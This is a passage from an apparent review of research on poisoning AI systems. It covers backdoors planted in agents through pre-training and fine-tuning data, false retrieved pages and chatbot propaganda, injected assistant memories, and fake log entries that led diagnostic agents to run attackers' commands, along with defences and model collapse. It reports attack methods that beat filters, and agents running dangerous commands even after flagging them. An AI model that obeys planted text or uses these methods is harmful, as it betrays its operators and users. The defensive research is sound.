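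They used two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear naturally in a request from someone who works there. The table shows the share of triggered requests for which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

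| Poison in the pre-training data | Requests where the attack worked |
|---|---|
| 250 documents (five runs, all three sizes) | 0% |
| 2,500 documents (four runs, all three sizes) | 0 to 1.4% |
| 50,000 documents (one run per size, rare characters only) | 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from smallest to largest model |
| 0.1% of tokens, 4-billion-parameter model, rare characters | 10.5% |
| 0.1% of tokens, 4-billion-parameter model, file path | 92.7% |

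Here, 250 documents had no effect. They were much shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents, at about 200 tokens each, but length doesn't explain the failure, because 2,500 documents also had almost no effect. Those contained about 500,000 tokens, more than all the altered text in the gibberish experiment. Either the behaviour is harder to plant or the clean training afterwards reduces the effect, and probably both are true.

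The results of the runs with up to 50,000 documents are also uncertain, because Hu and colleagues did each run only once. When they did repeat a run, the results varied widely. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with 0.1 percent poisoned data and the file path trigger scored between 24 and 84 percent, depending only on the random seed (the number that sets the order of the data and other chance details).

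Allowing 32 tries favors the attacker, though a widely used agent would encounter the same trigger many times. On a single try, the largest model issued the command in 50.9 percent of cases with the file path and 1.8 percent with the rare characters.

The attacks that worked survived the clean training. With the file path, the largest model's success rate was 30.2 percent after pre-training, 92.0 percent after the first stage of clean training and 92.7 percent at the end. The model could act on what it had learned from the poison only after the clean examples taught it how an agent responds to requests. This is almost the opposite of what Graf and colleagues found for opinions.

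Hu and colleagues think the poison persists partly because of how they wrote it. Their most effective documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose such as technical notes. Clean training teaches an agent to use its tools but doesn't contradict that fact. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent did much worse, reaching 3.2 percent compared with 92.7 percent for the prose. Ordinary prose is also harder to detect, and therefore harder to filter out. Clean training may remove a preference between two car makers more easily because any conversation can draw on that preference, whereas ordinary training examples rarely contain the trigger.

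The usual tests would not have revealed the poisoning to a developer. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. On a set of ordinary requests without the trigger, the finished agents never issued the attacker's command.

### Poisoned fine-tuning datasets

An attacker can bypass the long pre-training stage by poisoning one of the smaller datasets that developers use afterwards. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and saved copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

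Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, measured how many poisoned examples such an attack needs. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to take a hidden harmful action when a trigger was present. Across these runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as planted if it worked at least 90 percent of the time.

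The attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data. With about 1,000 or more, it usually succeeded, and the poisoned share showed no consistent relationship with success. This supports Souly and colleagues' conclusion that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though this test covered a much narrower range of clean data amounts. The number needed again depended on the behaviour, since switching GPT-3.5 Turbo to German took fewer than 100 examples.

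Near the threshold, chance strongly affected the results. Four runs with identical data finished with almost the same training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, but their backdoors worked between 23 and 99.7 percent of the time. A developer could not have told from the loss how well each model's backdoor worked.

Clean examples helped to hide the backdoor. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models took the harmful action on no more than 2 percent of ordinary requests. When most of the examples were poisoned, only 7 of 27 models did, and the rest would have been easier to catch. A developer who follows the advice to use more clean examples than poisoned ones may therefore end up with a model that is just as compromised but harder to recognise.

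A thousand examples is not many for a company that supplies training data. Hu and colleagues used about 135,000 examples in the first stage of their clean training, so a thousand would have been 0.7 percent. Someone with access to that dataset could add that many far more easily than an outsider could place thousands of comments on the web.

### Models at the frontier

No published experiment has measured how much altered training data changes the largest commercial models. The biggest model in these pre-training studies had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while the Dolma 3 mix has about 23 times as many tokens. Souly and colleagues used at most 40 tokens per parameter, but training a 13-billion-parameter model on the whole mix would use more than 450. Their finding that extra clean text makes little difference may well hold at that ratio, but they varied the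 amount of clean text only over a fourfold range at any one model size.

The evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that size made no difference in their experiment. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with size when the altered share of the training data was fixed at 0.1 percent, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found that, at the lowest dose, larger models absorbed more of the planted opinion during pre-training but then lost more of it in tuning. The studies tested different behaviours and used different training, so none shows what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger.

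These experiments also left out some steps of commercial training. Many developers train on high-quality text between pre-training and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison persists through this stage. Commercial post-training is also much longer and more varied than in these studies, which might remove more of the poison or, as with the agents, bring out its effects.

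Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented case in which a hidden behaviour planted in advance caused coordinated destruction through agents, although each component of such an attack had been demonstrated in the laboratory. A backdoor that nobody has triggered would leave no incident to report, so the lack of documented cases is better evidence that such attacks have rarely done visible damage than that few models contain backdoors.

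Anthropic argues that publishing the 250-document result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. It also says that attackers were already limited mainly by how hard it is to get their text into a corpus, rather than by how many documents they could write. Both points are reasonable for web data but weaker for a fine-tuning dataset from a supplier, where an insider already has access and the developer may have little reason to check for poisoning.

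## Manipulating the data a system reads while in use

An attacker who alters training data has to wait for a developer to train and release a model, but altered operational data can change a system's next answer. This is because the software puts the documents, memories or logs it looks up into the *prompt*, the text a model receives before it responds. If the next prompt doesn't contain the false text, the model answers normally again, because its weights have not changed.

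The model may treat the false text as evidence and repeat it or act on it. It may also treat the text as an instruction, as with the prompt injections that Common Crawl found, and do something that neither the user nor the operator wanted. Developers train models not to follow commands in documents. This training helps less against a plain false statement, because a model that looks things up is meant to rely on most of what it finds.

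| Store | Who can add false text | When the system reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can publish a web page or edit the document store | When it is among the best matches for a question | Until someone removes the document and the search index drops it |
| Assistant memory | Anyone whose link, page or email gets the assistant to save a note | In later conversations, often about other subjects | Until someone deletes the note |
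| Telemetry | Anyone who can send requests to the server | When an agent investigates a problem | Until the log entry expires, though a harmful repair lasts until someone reverses it |

### Retrieved documents

Retrieval software usually converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. It then gives the model the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Web search also uses other signals, such as a site's reputation.

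A false document therefore has to meet two conditions. The software must select it, and once selected it must steer the model's answer:

P(attack works) = P(selected) × P(steers the answer, if selected)

If the software selects a false page for half of the relevant questions, and the page steers the answer in 60 percent of those cases, the attack works for 30 percent of the questions.

An early experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), showed that an attacker could meet both conditions with very few documents. For each targeted question, the researchers added five false documents to a collection of millions of texts, and the systems gave the false answer over 90 percent of the time. Five were enough because a false document competes only with other passages on the same question. If the software passes on the five best matches, five well-written false documents can fill all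 five places, and the model never receives the true ones.

The models in that experiment are now old, and the attacker had to know the questions in advance and get documents into the store. The number of documents needed also grows with the number of questions, so targeting a thousand questions at the same rate would take 5,000 documents. An attacker could try to avoid this with one document that matches many unrelated questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, call this a sinkhole document and suggest that operators look for any document that keeps ranking highly in unrelated conversations.

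Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tried a similar attack on the open web in early 2026 and discussed it in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He spent 20 minutes writing a page for a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page cited a nonexistent championship and put Germain first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were all repeating the ranking, according to the account Schneier (2026) quotes in *Poisoning AI Training Data*.

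Despite Schneier's title, the page almost certainly reached the chatbots through retrieval, not training. Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model took weeks, so a page could hardly have entered several companies' models in a day. Some chatbots had noted that the page might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying it was not satire, they appeared to take it more seriously for a while, which also suggests retrieval.

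The page was easy to select because it had no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed almost no searches for the topic. A false page about a popular subject would have to outrank many established ones. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the ranking, but Germain's account doesn't establish whether Claude rejected the page as unreliable or never found it.

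News coverage soon supplied the missing information. On the day of Schneier's post, an anonymous commenter reported asking another chatbot, Grok, the same question. Its answer identified Germain as the self-proclaimed champion and described the article as a deliberate fake. This is only one person's report, but it fits how retrieval works, since new pages can quickly change an answer, whether they correct it or corrupt it.

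### Propaganda in chatbot answers

The Pravda network, whose pages have also been accumulating in Common Crawl, is the best-known suspected attempt to manipulate this data for political ends. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported on a test of ten chatbots. The test used 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to The Decoder. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 percent of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network had 150 sites and mostly republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

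Much of the coverage described this as an attack on training data, as in Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). But the NewsGuard statement that Meduza quotes refers to the data that chatbots retrieve. A false answer alone doesn't show which kind of data it came from, because a chatbot with web search may have learned the claim in training, looked it up while answering, or both.

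Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much less alarming result in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions based on Pravda's claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site.

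They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest of two of NewsGuard's questions, in which ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected the false claims and linked to fact-checkers.

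The averages don't show how much the chatbots differed. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, which cited the network in up to a third of its 104 answers. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5 percent of its answers, but rarely or never cited Pravda, so its errors may have come from other pages or from its training.

Copilot's citations show that a page can be selected without steering the answer. Only four of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site used it to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation, though about ten presented the claim as one side of conflicting reports.

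The main disagreement is over why Pravda's pages appeared. Alyukov and colleagues blame *data voids*, subjects on which reliable outlets have published little. Of the 34 citations, 14 appeared in answers to NewsGuard's narrow questions and 20 in answers to five narrow questions that the researchers based on specific Pravda stories. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that if Russia had successfully "groomed" the models, Pravda would have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions.

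That test is reasonable for altered training data but poor for altered retrieval. A page can be selected only if it outranks the alternatives, so a deliberate campaign would also succeed mainly where reliable pages are scarce, as Germain's did. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void artificially. *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), describes earlier research in which hostile states appeared to be targeting data voids to influence chatbots. An article in Lawfare distinguishes chatbots that accidentally repeat widely copied falsehoods from deliberate attempts to corrupt them, but both depend on data voids.

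The 2025 study is good evidence that Pravda seldom misled people who asked ordinary questions. It is weaker evidence about the network's intentions, or about what chatbots tell a user who asks about an obscure Ukrainian laboratory after reading a rumour. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so neither 33 nor 5 percent is a reliable estimate for today's chatbots. Whichever explanation is right, reliable reporting on neglected subjects would help because it would give the software better sources to select.

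### Assistant memory

Many assistants save notes about a user's preferences, projects and standing instructions. The assistant writes many of these notes itself, so an outsider who gets the assistant to save a false one doesn't need access to where the notes are stored. A false note also competes with fewer other entries than a false web page does, because one person's memory may hold only a few dozen notes, and the software may add them all to every prompt.

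In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were advertising themselves by planting instructions in the memory of AI assistants. Some websites have a "summarise with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The visitor may never notice the instruction, which could influence the assistant's advice weeks later. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance director who clicks such a button on a blog and later asks the same assistant which supplier to choose.

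Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for adding the buttons to a website was already available, marketed as a way to improve a company's visibility in AI answers.

These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or how many later recommendations changed. It says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count may also leave out many attempts, because it came from links in emails and most of these buttons are on web pages.

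A successful note could have effects the company did not intend. Microsoft points out that many of these sites also carry comments and forums. An assistant that trusts the whole site may give extra weight to a stranger's comment there, so the motoring comment described earlier could gain influence from a note the commenter had nothing to do with.

An agent's memory can also carry an attacker's instructions from one website to another. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent read one altered product page and saved the attacker's instructions as a memory. The agent later recalled them on other sites, where they got past its permission checks. In another experiment the paper cites, an attacker who could write to a shared memory store planted entries that the agent recalled only when a user's request contained a particular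 phrase. The agent performed normally on other requests, so routine tests would probably not have revealed the entries.

Memory software merges old notes to save space, and it may keep a statement but drop the record of who made it. A shop's claim about its own product can then look like something the user said. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found this loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored note with its authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted.

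Correcting a note does not always remove the original either, because some memory systems only add entries and keep the old statement beside the new one. When facts changed, agents with this kind of memory did worse than agents with no memory, while systems that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate.

Rewinding a conversation may not remove all the effects of false text, because servers save some of the model's intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them. In tests on seven families of open models, calculations left over from an abandoned part of a conversation changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the text was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the saved calculations fixed every case.

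### Log entries written by outsiders

Companies increasingly use AI agents to diagnose and repair faults in their computer systems, a practice known as AIOps (AI for IT operations). These agents rely on telemetry, the data that systems record about their own operation, which can include text written by outsiders. An outsider can easily insert text by sending a faulty request, because servers often record part of each one to help engineers investigate.

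*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2026) tested whether this was enough to mislead an agent. The paper's attack program, AIOpsDoom, explores a website and sends it faulty requests containing text chosen by the attacker. It needs no password or knowledge of the agent. On one test application, a social network, 120 requests produced 29 altered log entries.

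The planted text contains a false explanation for the errors and a repair that would fix them if the explanation were true, but no orders to the agent. The researchers tried three harmful repairs: installing software from the attacker's source, going back to a version with known security flaws, and weakening a security setting.

The faulty requests also cause a burst of real errors. In the experiment, more than 100 errors in a minute triggered an alert that started the agent, so the attacker created both the problem the agent had to investigate and the false explanation for it. Comparing the logs with other measurements would not necessarily expose the attack, because the error count really had risen.

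The researchers ran five trials of each combination of three applications, two kinds of agent, two models and the three repairs. The agent recommended or carried out the attacker's repair in about 90 percent of the 180 trials. The attack worked least often, at 82 percent, on a hotel booking application. That application recorded only the addresses of outsiders' requests, and this garbled the planted text. The attack succeeded in 96 percent of trials with GPT-4o and 84 percent with the newer GPT-4.1.

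The attack still worked when the agent inspected the system on a schedule rather than in response to an alert, succeeding in 11 of 15 trials with the most resistant combination of agent and model.

Openly telling the agent what to do was much less effective than giving it false explanations. The researchers tried ten standard prompt injections, three times each, on the combination that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and the agent identified the text as malicious in about 54 percent of cases. Microsoft's and Meta's filters for catching prompt injections missed all the false explanations, and a third filter, DataSentinel, caught 15 percent.

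Requiring a person to approve repairs would reduce the risk, but the agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing. In one case the agent looked up the exact version of the server software, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the diagnosis. An engineer who checked the version would have found it correct.

### Differences between models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old by late 2026 standards. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested a wider range of models in April 2026, using 32 altered entries in cloud logs and similar records. Each entry contained a harmful command, usually presented as the recommended repair. Shah gave each model every entry five times, for 160 trials per model, and intercepted the commands so none took effect. In a second set of trials, Shah told the models to report their findings without carrying out any repairs. A third set used ten harmless records.

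| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it after being told not to make repairs | Ran a dangerous command after reading harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
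| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows failures that occurred without an attacker. Some of the harmless records described past incidents and the repairs engineers had made, and a model that treats every command in a log as an instruction may repeat those repairs. Llama took a dangerous action in almost half of these trials.

Noticing an attack did not always stop a model from acting. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the planted text in 128 of 160 trials but ran a dangerous command in 25, and in 14 of those it ran the attacker's command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command but ran dangerous commands of its own in 31 trials. In one case, Gemini recognised a command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and issued the rest, which was a command to change a system setting.

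The log format also hid the attacks from filters. Google's filter caught none of the 32 entries and Microsoft's caught one, although both recognised the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log. Shah wrote all the entries and did not test any company's actual agent, so the percentages are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a real attack would work.

False log entries can also conceal a break-in. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested AI assistants that help security staff interpret logs. A successful attack could make the assistant leave an intrusion out of its summary or recommend no action on a confirmed one. When the assistant had only a simple prompt, the attacks worked 26.6 percent of the time on average across several tasks and methods. The strongest defence reduced this to 11.8 percent. Some methods worked much more often than the average. One that supplied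 misleading context succeeded in 96 percent of summaries by GPT-4o mini with the simple prompt.

Some security tools read logs that contain text supplied by intruders. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) built an agent that investigates anyone who touches a decoy, a fake store of files set up to attract intruders. Cloud providers record the file names an intruder chooses exactly as written, so an intruder who suspects a decoy can use them to leave messages for the agent. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend separating the provider's own records from text the visitor supplied, and marking that text as data before the model reads it. They acknowledge that their prototype does not yet do this.

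### Removing outsiders' words from logs

Pasquini and colleagues go further and remove the visitor's text altogether. Their defence, AIOpsShield, first sends requests containing a unique marker to the company's own application and searches the telemetry for the marker. It then builds a template for each kind of entry. The three test applications needed 12, 84 and 132 templates.

When the agent later requests logs, AIOpsShield replaces everything an outsider could have written with a neutral label, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still link twenty errors to one visitor. Engineers keep the original logs.

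None of the attacks worked when the researchers repeated them with AIOpsShield in place. They also tested whether the agent could still do its job by running it three times on each of 12 tasks. It succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

That second test was fairly narrow. Each of the 12 tasks involved either a wrongly configured network port or a missing database user, and an outsider's words would not help diagnose either fault. They would help if a particular request was crashing the server. They matter even more to a security assistant, because a strange request may be the main evidence of an attack. Pasquini and colleagues warn that their attack could also work against security assistants, but AIOpsShield might remove much of the text those assistants need to read.

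AIOpsShield also protects only the places its first stage finds. The company has an advantage in finding them because it knows its own code, while an attacker has to guess. But the application may change after the templates are made, and some log messages have no regular structure to match. The defence also does not cover other material the agent reads, such as documents or tools from a compromised supplier.

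No later study appears to have tested AIOpsShield. The closest challenge is *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), which studied text that imitates the punctuation separating fields of structured data. Cleaning the untrusted fields reduced the attacks' success rate to at most 3.0 percent in JSON, a common data format, and at most 26.7 percent in web pages. But it also removed web addresses and file paths that the agents needed for ordinary tasks, so the paper calls the defence impractical.

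The two results are compatible because an agent repairing a server can often work without text written by visitors, while an agent shopping or answering questions on the web needs such text. AIOpsShield is therefore promising for the job it was designed for, but unsuitable for retrieved documents, which a system looks up in order to read what outsiders wrote. It is unsuitable for most assistant memories for the same reason.

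Limiting what an agent can do works for all three stores because it does not depend on recognising the false text. Shah recommends giving a diagnostic agent read-only tools, requiring a person to approve any change, and having separate software block dangerous commands. An agent with read-only tools could still give a false diagnosis, but it could not install the attacker's software.

These limits also make an agent less useful, since a company that wants faults repaired overnight may not want to wake an engineer to approve each step. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such agents, found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change systems themselves.

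## Errors and tampering carried by data that AI creates

AI systems now write much of what later systems read and learn from, so one model's mistake, or a falsehood that someone planted in its output, can end up in another model. Developers have models write examples or rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, then add the results directly to a training corpus. Text that people publish with a chatbot's help gets into training only if a crawler collects it and it passes a developer's filters. Companies also keep users' conversations with their assistants, and some train on them. Cursor, for example, had permission to train on its customers' coding sessions. Developers also use agents' step-by-step records of what they saw and did to train smaller, cheaper agents.

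A developer knows which text its own models wrote, but it generally can't tell which pages in a web crawl came from someone else's model, and there are now many such pages.

### How much of the web AI writes

About 35 percent of newly published websites contained AI-written or AI-assisted text by the first half of 2025, according to *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled English pages that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They took the longest paragraph from each page, discarded those with fewer than 100 words, and ran the remaining paragraphs through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing.

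More recent surveys give different figures, largely because they count different pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined English pages from Common Crawl's archive. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive but included every language. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a study by the company Graphite, which looked only at articles, including list-style ones.

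| Source | Pages counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published, English | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Axios (Graphite's study) | New articles, English | Early 2025 to March 2026 | About half |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Published since ChatGPT's release, English | July 2026 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages, English | July 2026 | 10% |
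| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | About 24% |

The 35 percent figure for July 2026 covers everything published since November 2022, when AI text was still rare, so the share among the newest pages is probably higher. The figure is also based on the 10 to 15 percent of pages that carry a publication date. The Pew Research Center, where Bestvater and colleagues work, says these pages are not a random subset.

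The figures in the last two rows differ by more than a month's gap can explain. Including other languages should have lowered the second figure, since English pages contain more AI text. However, Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages their detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for pages that detectors miss or wrongly flag. Leaving out pages with very little text may also have contributed to the difference.

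For training, the share of AI text in a whole crawl matters more than its share of new pages, because a crawl also collects older pages. Visokay and colleagues found that the share in a whole crawl had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year before that. AI text was most common on small sites that few others link to, at 27.5 percent of pages, and least common on the best-connected sites, at 11.6 percent. A developer that favours well-known sites will therefore collect less AI text, but filters that select for tidy prose may let more of it through.

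### Losing variety

Training on a model's output can make the next model worse even if nobody has tampered with the data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this *model collapse*. Early on, the models lose the rare cases in the original data. Later, their output bears little resemblance to that data and often has much less variety.

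The effect appears even in a very simple model, such as a normal distribution, or bell curve. This model has only two numbers to learn, the mean and the variance, which measures how spread out the values are. Suppose the first curve has a variance of 1, and each later curve takes its mean and variance from 100 values drawn only from the curve before it.

The usual first way to calculate the variance is to add up the squared distances from the sample's mean and divide by 100. This comes out slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. On average, the result is 99 percent of the variance of the curve that produced the sample, so after t rounds:

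expected variance = 0.99^t

After 100 rounds, the variance is about 37 percent of the original. At the start, about one in 22 values lay more than two standard deviations from the centre. If the centre has not moved, about one in 1,000 now lies beyond that same distance. In a body of text, the equivalent of these outlying values would be unusual words, minority dialects or facts that only a few pages mention.

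A typical run loses more variance than the average suggests. Each round multiplies the variance by a random amount, and a few runs that keep a high variance by chance pull up the average. Across many runs, the median variance after 100 rounds would be about 13 percent of its starting value.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the 1 percent error and keeps the average variance across many runs at 1, but it doesn't prevent collapse. The variance in the median run still falls to about 36 percent of its starting value after 100 rounds, and Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in a single run shrinks towards zero with probability 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run is the one to worry about, because no developer can afford to train a large model many times and average the results.

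Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated this for several generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

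### Keeping the original data

Developers would not normally throw away all their old data in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with adding each model's output to everything collected before. They trained a series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. Errors on held-out text grew with each generation when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to the old ones.

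The models in the second series had more text to learn from, so the researchers also trained models on the same growing amount of text, all of it synthetic. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that the second series did better because its text included the original stories.

The same change keeps the bell curve from collapsing. If each round adds 100 values to the existing data and fits a new curve to all of it, the expected loss in round k is only 1/(100k²) of the variance. These losses shrink so fast that their total stays small, however many rounds are run.

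| Rounds | Expected variance if new values replace old | Expected variance if new values join old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.984 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.984 |

Keeping the old data did not work equally well for every kind of model. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues experimented with pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly even though the original photographs stayed in the training set. The models kept producing both men and women but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

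Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one case, two teams looked at the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team counted any increase in error as collapse, while the other, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, counted only errors that keep growing and concluded that collapse had been avoided.

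The bell curve example shows how both can be right. After 100 rounds of additions, the pile holds 10,000 values, but only the first 100 came from the original distribution. The estimated variance is typically off by about 18 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for 10,000 values from the original distribution. The errors have stopped growing, but nearly all the added data was useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data, so this example would count as collapse.

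Schaeffer and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on the 2024 experiments, conclude that ordinary good practice avoids the most dramatic scenarios but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Reviews published in 2026 agree less about when collapse occurs. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) describes an outcome that depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains, and how the dataset grows. It also cites a proof that keeping old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

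The conditional view fits the evidence better. Old Common Crawl releases remain available and developers train on them, so experiments that delete all original data don't match actual practice. A slow loss of variety is more plausible. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other pages. They found no significant sign that the spread of AI text had made the web less accurate.

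A 2021 web crawl preserves how people wrote before chatbots were widely used, but it doesn't cover more recent subjects. Developers who want a model to cover 2026 have to train it on pages written in 2026, and a purely human-written collection of text on those subjects may never have existed.

### Planted claims that survive rewriting

Some people generate text to spoil AI training. Nepenthes is a program that traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of automatically generated pages. It strings words together according to how often they follow one another, so the text looks like English but makes no sense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched FineWeb for this text and found one page, which FineWeb's language filter had scored as English with 98.5 percent confidence.

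One page is about what the researchers expected. The crawl in question had captured 34 maze pages, and when the researchers rebuilt FineWeb's filters and ran archived maze pages through them, 3 percent got through. The amount is tiny, but those filters judged how the text looked, and a maze page can look acceptable.

Rewriting web pages with a language model removes gibberish much better than it removes planted opinions, which often survive. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase poisoned documents in the style of Wikipedia, in passages of at most 225 words.

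| What the attacker planted | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| The harmful answers themselves | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

A fluently written false claim can survive paraphrasing because its meaning stays the same in other words, whereas a trigger stops working if its exact characters change. The researchers asked for a paraphrase rather than a fact check, so leaving out the false claim would have been a mistake.

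Rewriting can make a planted claim harder to find. A claim planted in a comment often differs in tone and punctuation from the article above it, and a rewriting model smooths out those differences. A developer who rewrites the same page several times to get more training text may also end up with several versions of the claim that deduplication software doesn't recognize as duplicates.

Audits that compare wording have a similar weakness, because they can miss a falsehood or a test question that has been reworded. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked whether rewritten text contained questions from the tests that developers use to evaluate models. In the worst case, 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents (0.057 percent) shared a run of ten words or word pieces with a test question. This is good evidence that few questions were copied exactly, but it doesn't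 rule out reworded ones.

Graf and colleagues measured only whether the claims remained in the text. They did not train a model on the rewritten documents, and rewriting may weaken the poison even when the claim survives. The claim kept its question-and-answer layout in only 34.3 percent of the documents, and without question-and-answer labels the planted preference did not survive instruction tuning in their largest model.

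### Poisoned records of agents

A prompt injection normally affects one session. If somebody saves a record of that session and trains on it, the effect can become permanent.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied a common way of training agents. A developer has a large model, the teacher, carry out tasks with websites or software tools, and then fine-tunes a smaller model, the student, on records of the teacher's work. An attacker without access to those records hides an instruction in a web page or a tool's output that the teacher will read. If the teacher obeys, the student learns from a record of an agent reading that text and sending private information to the attacker's server.

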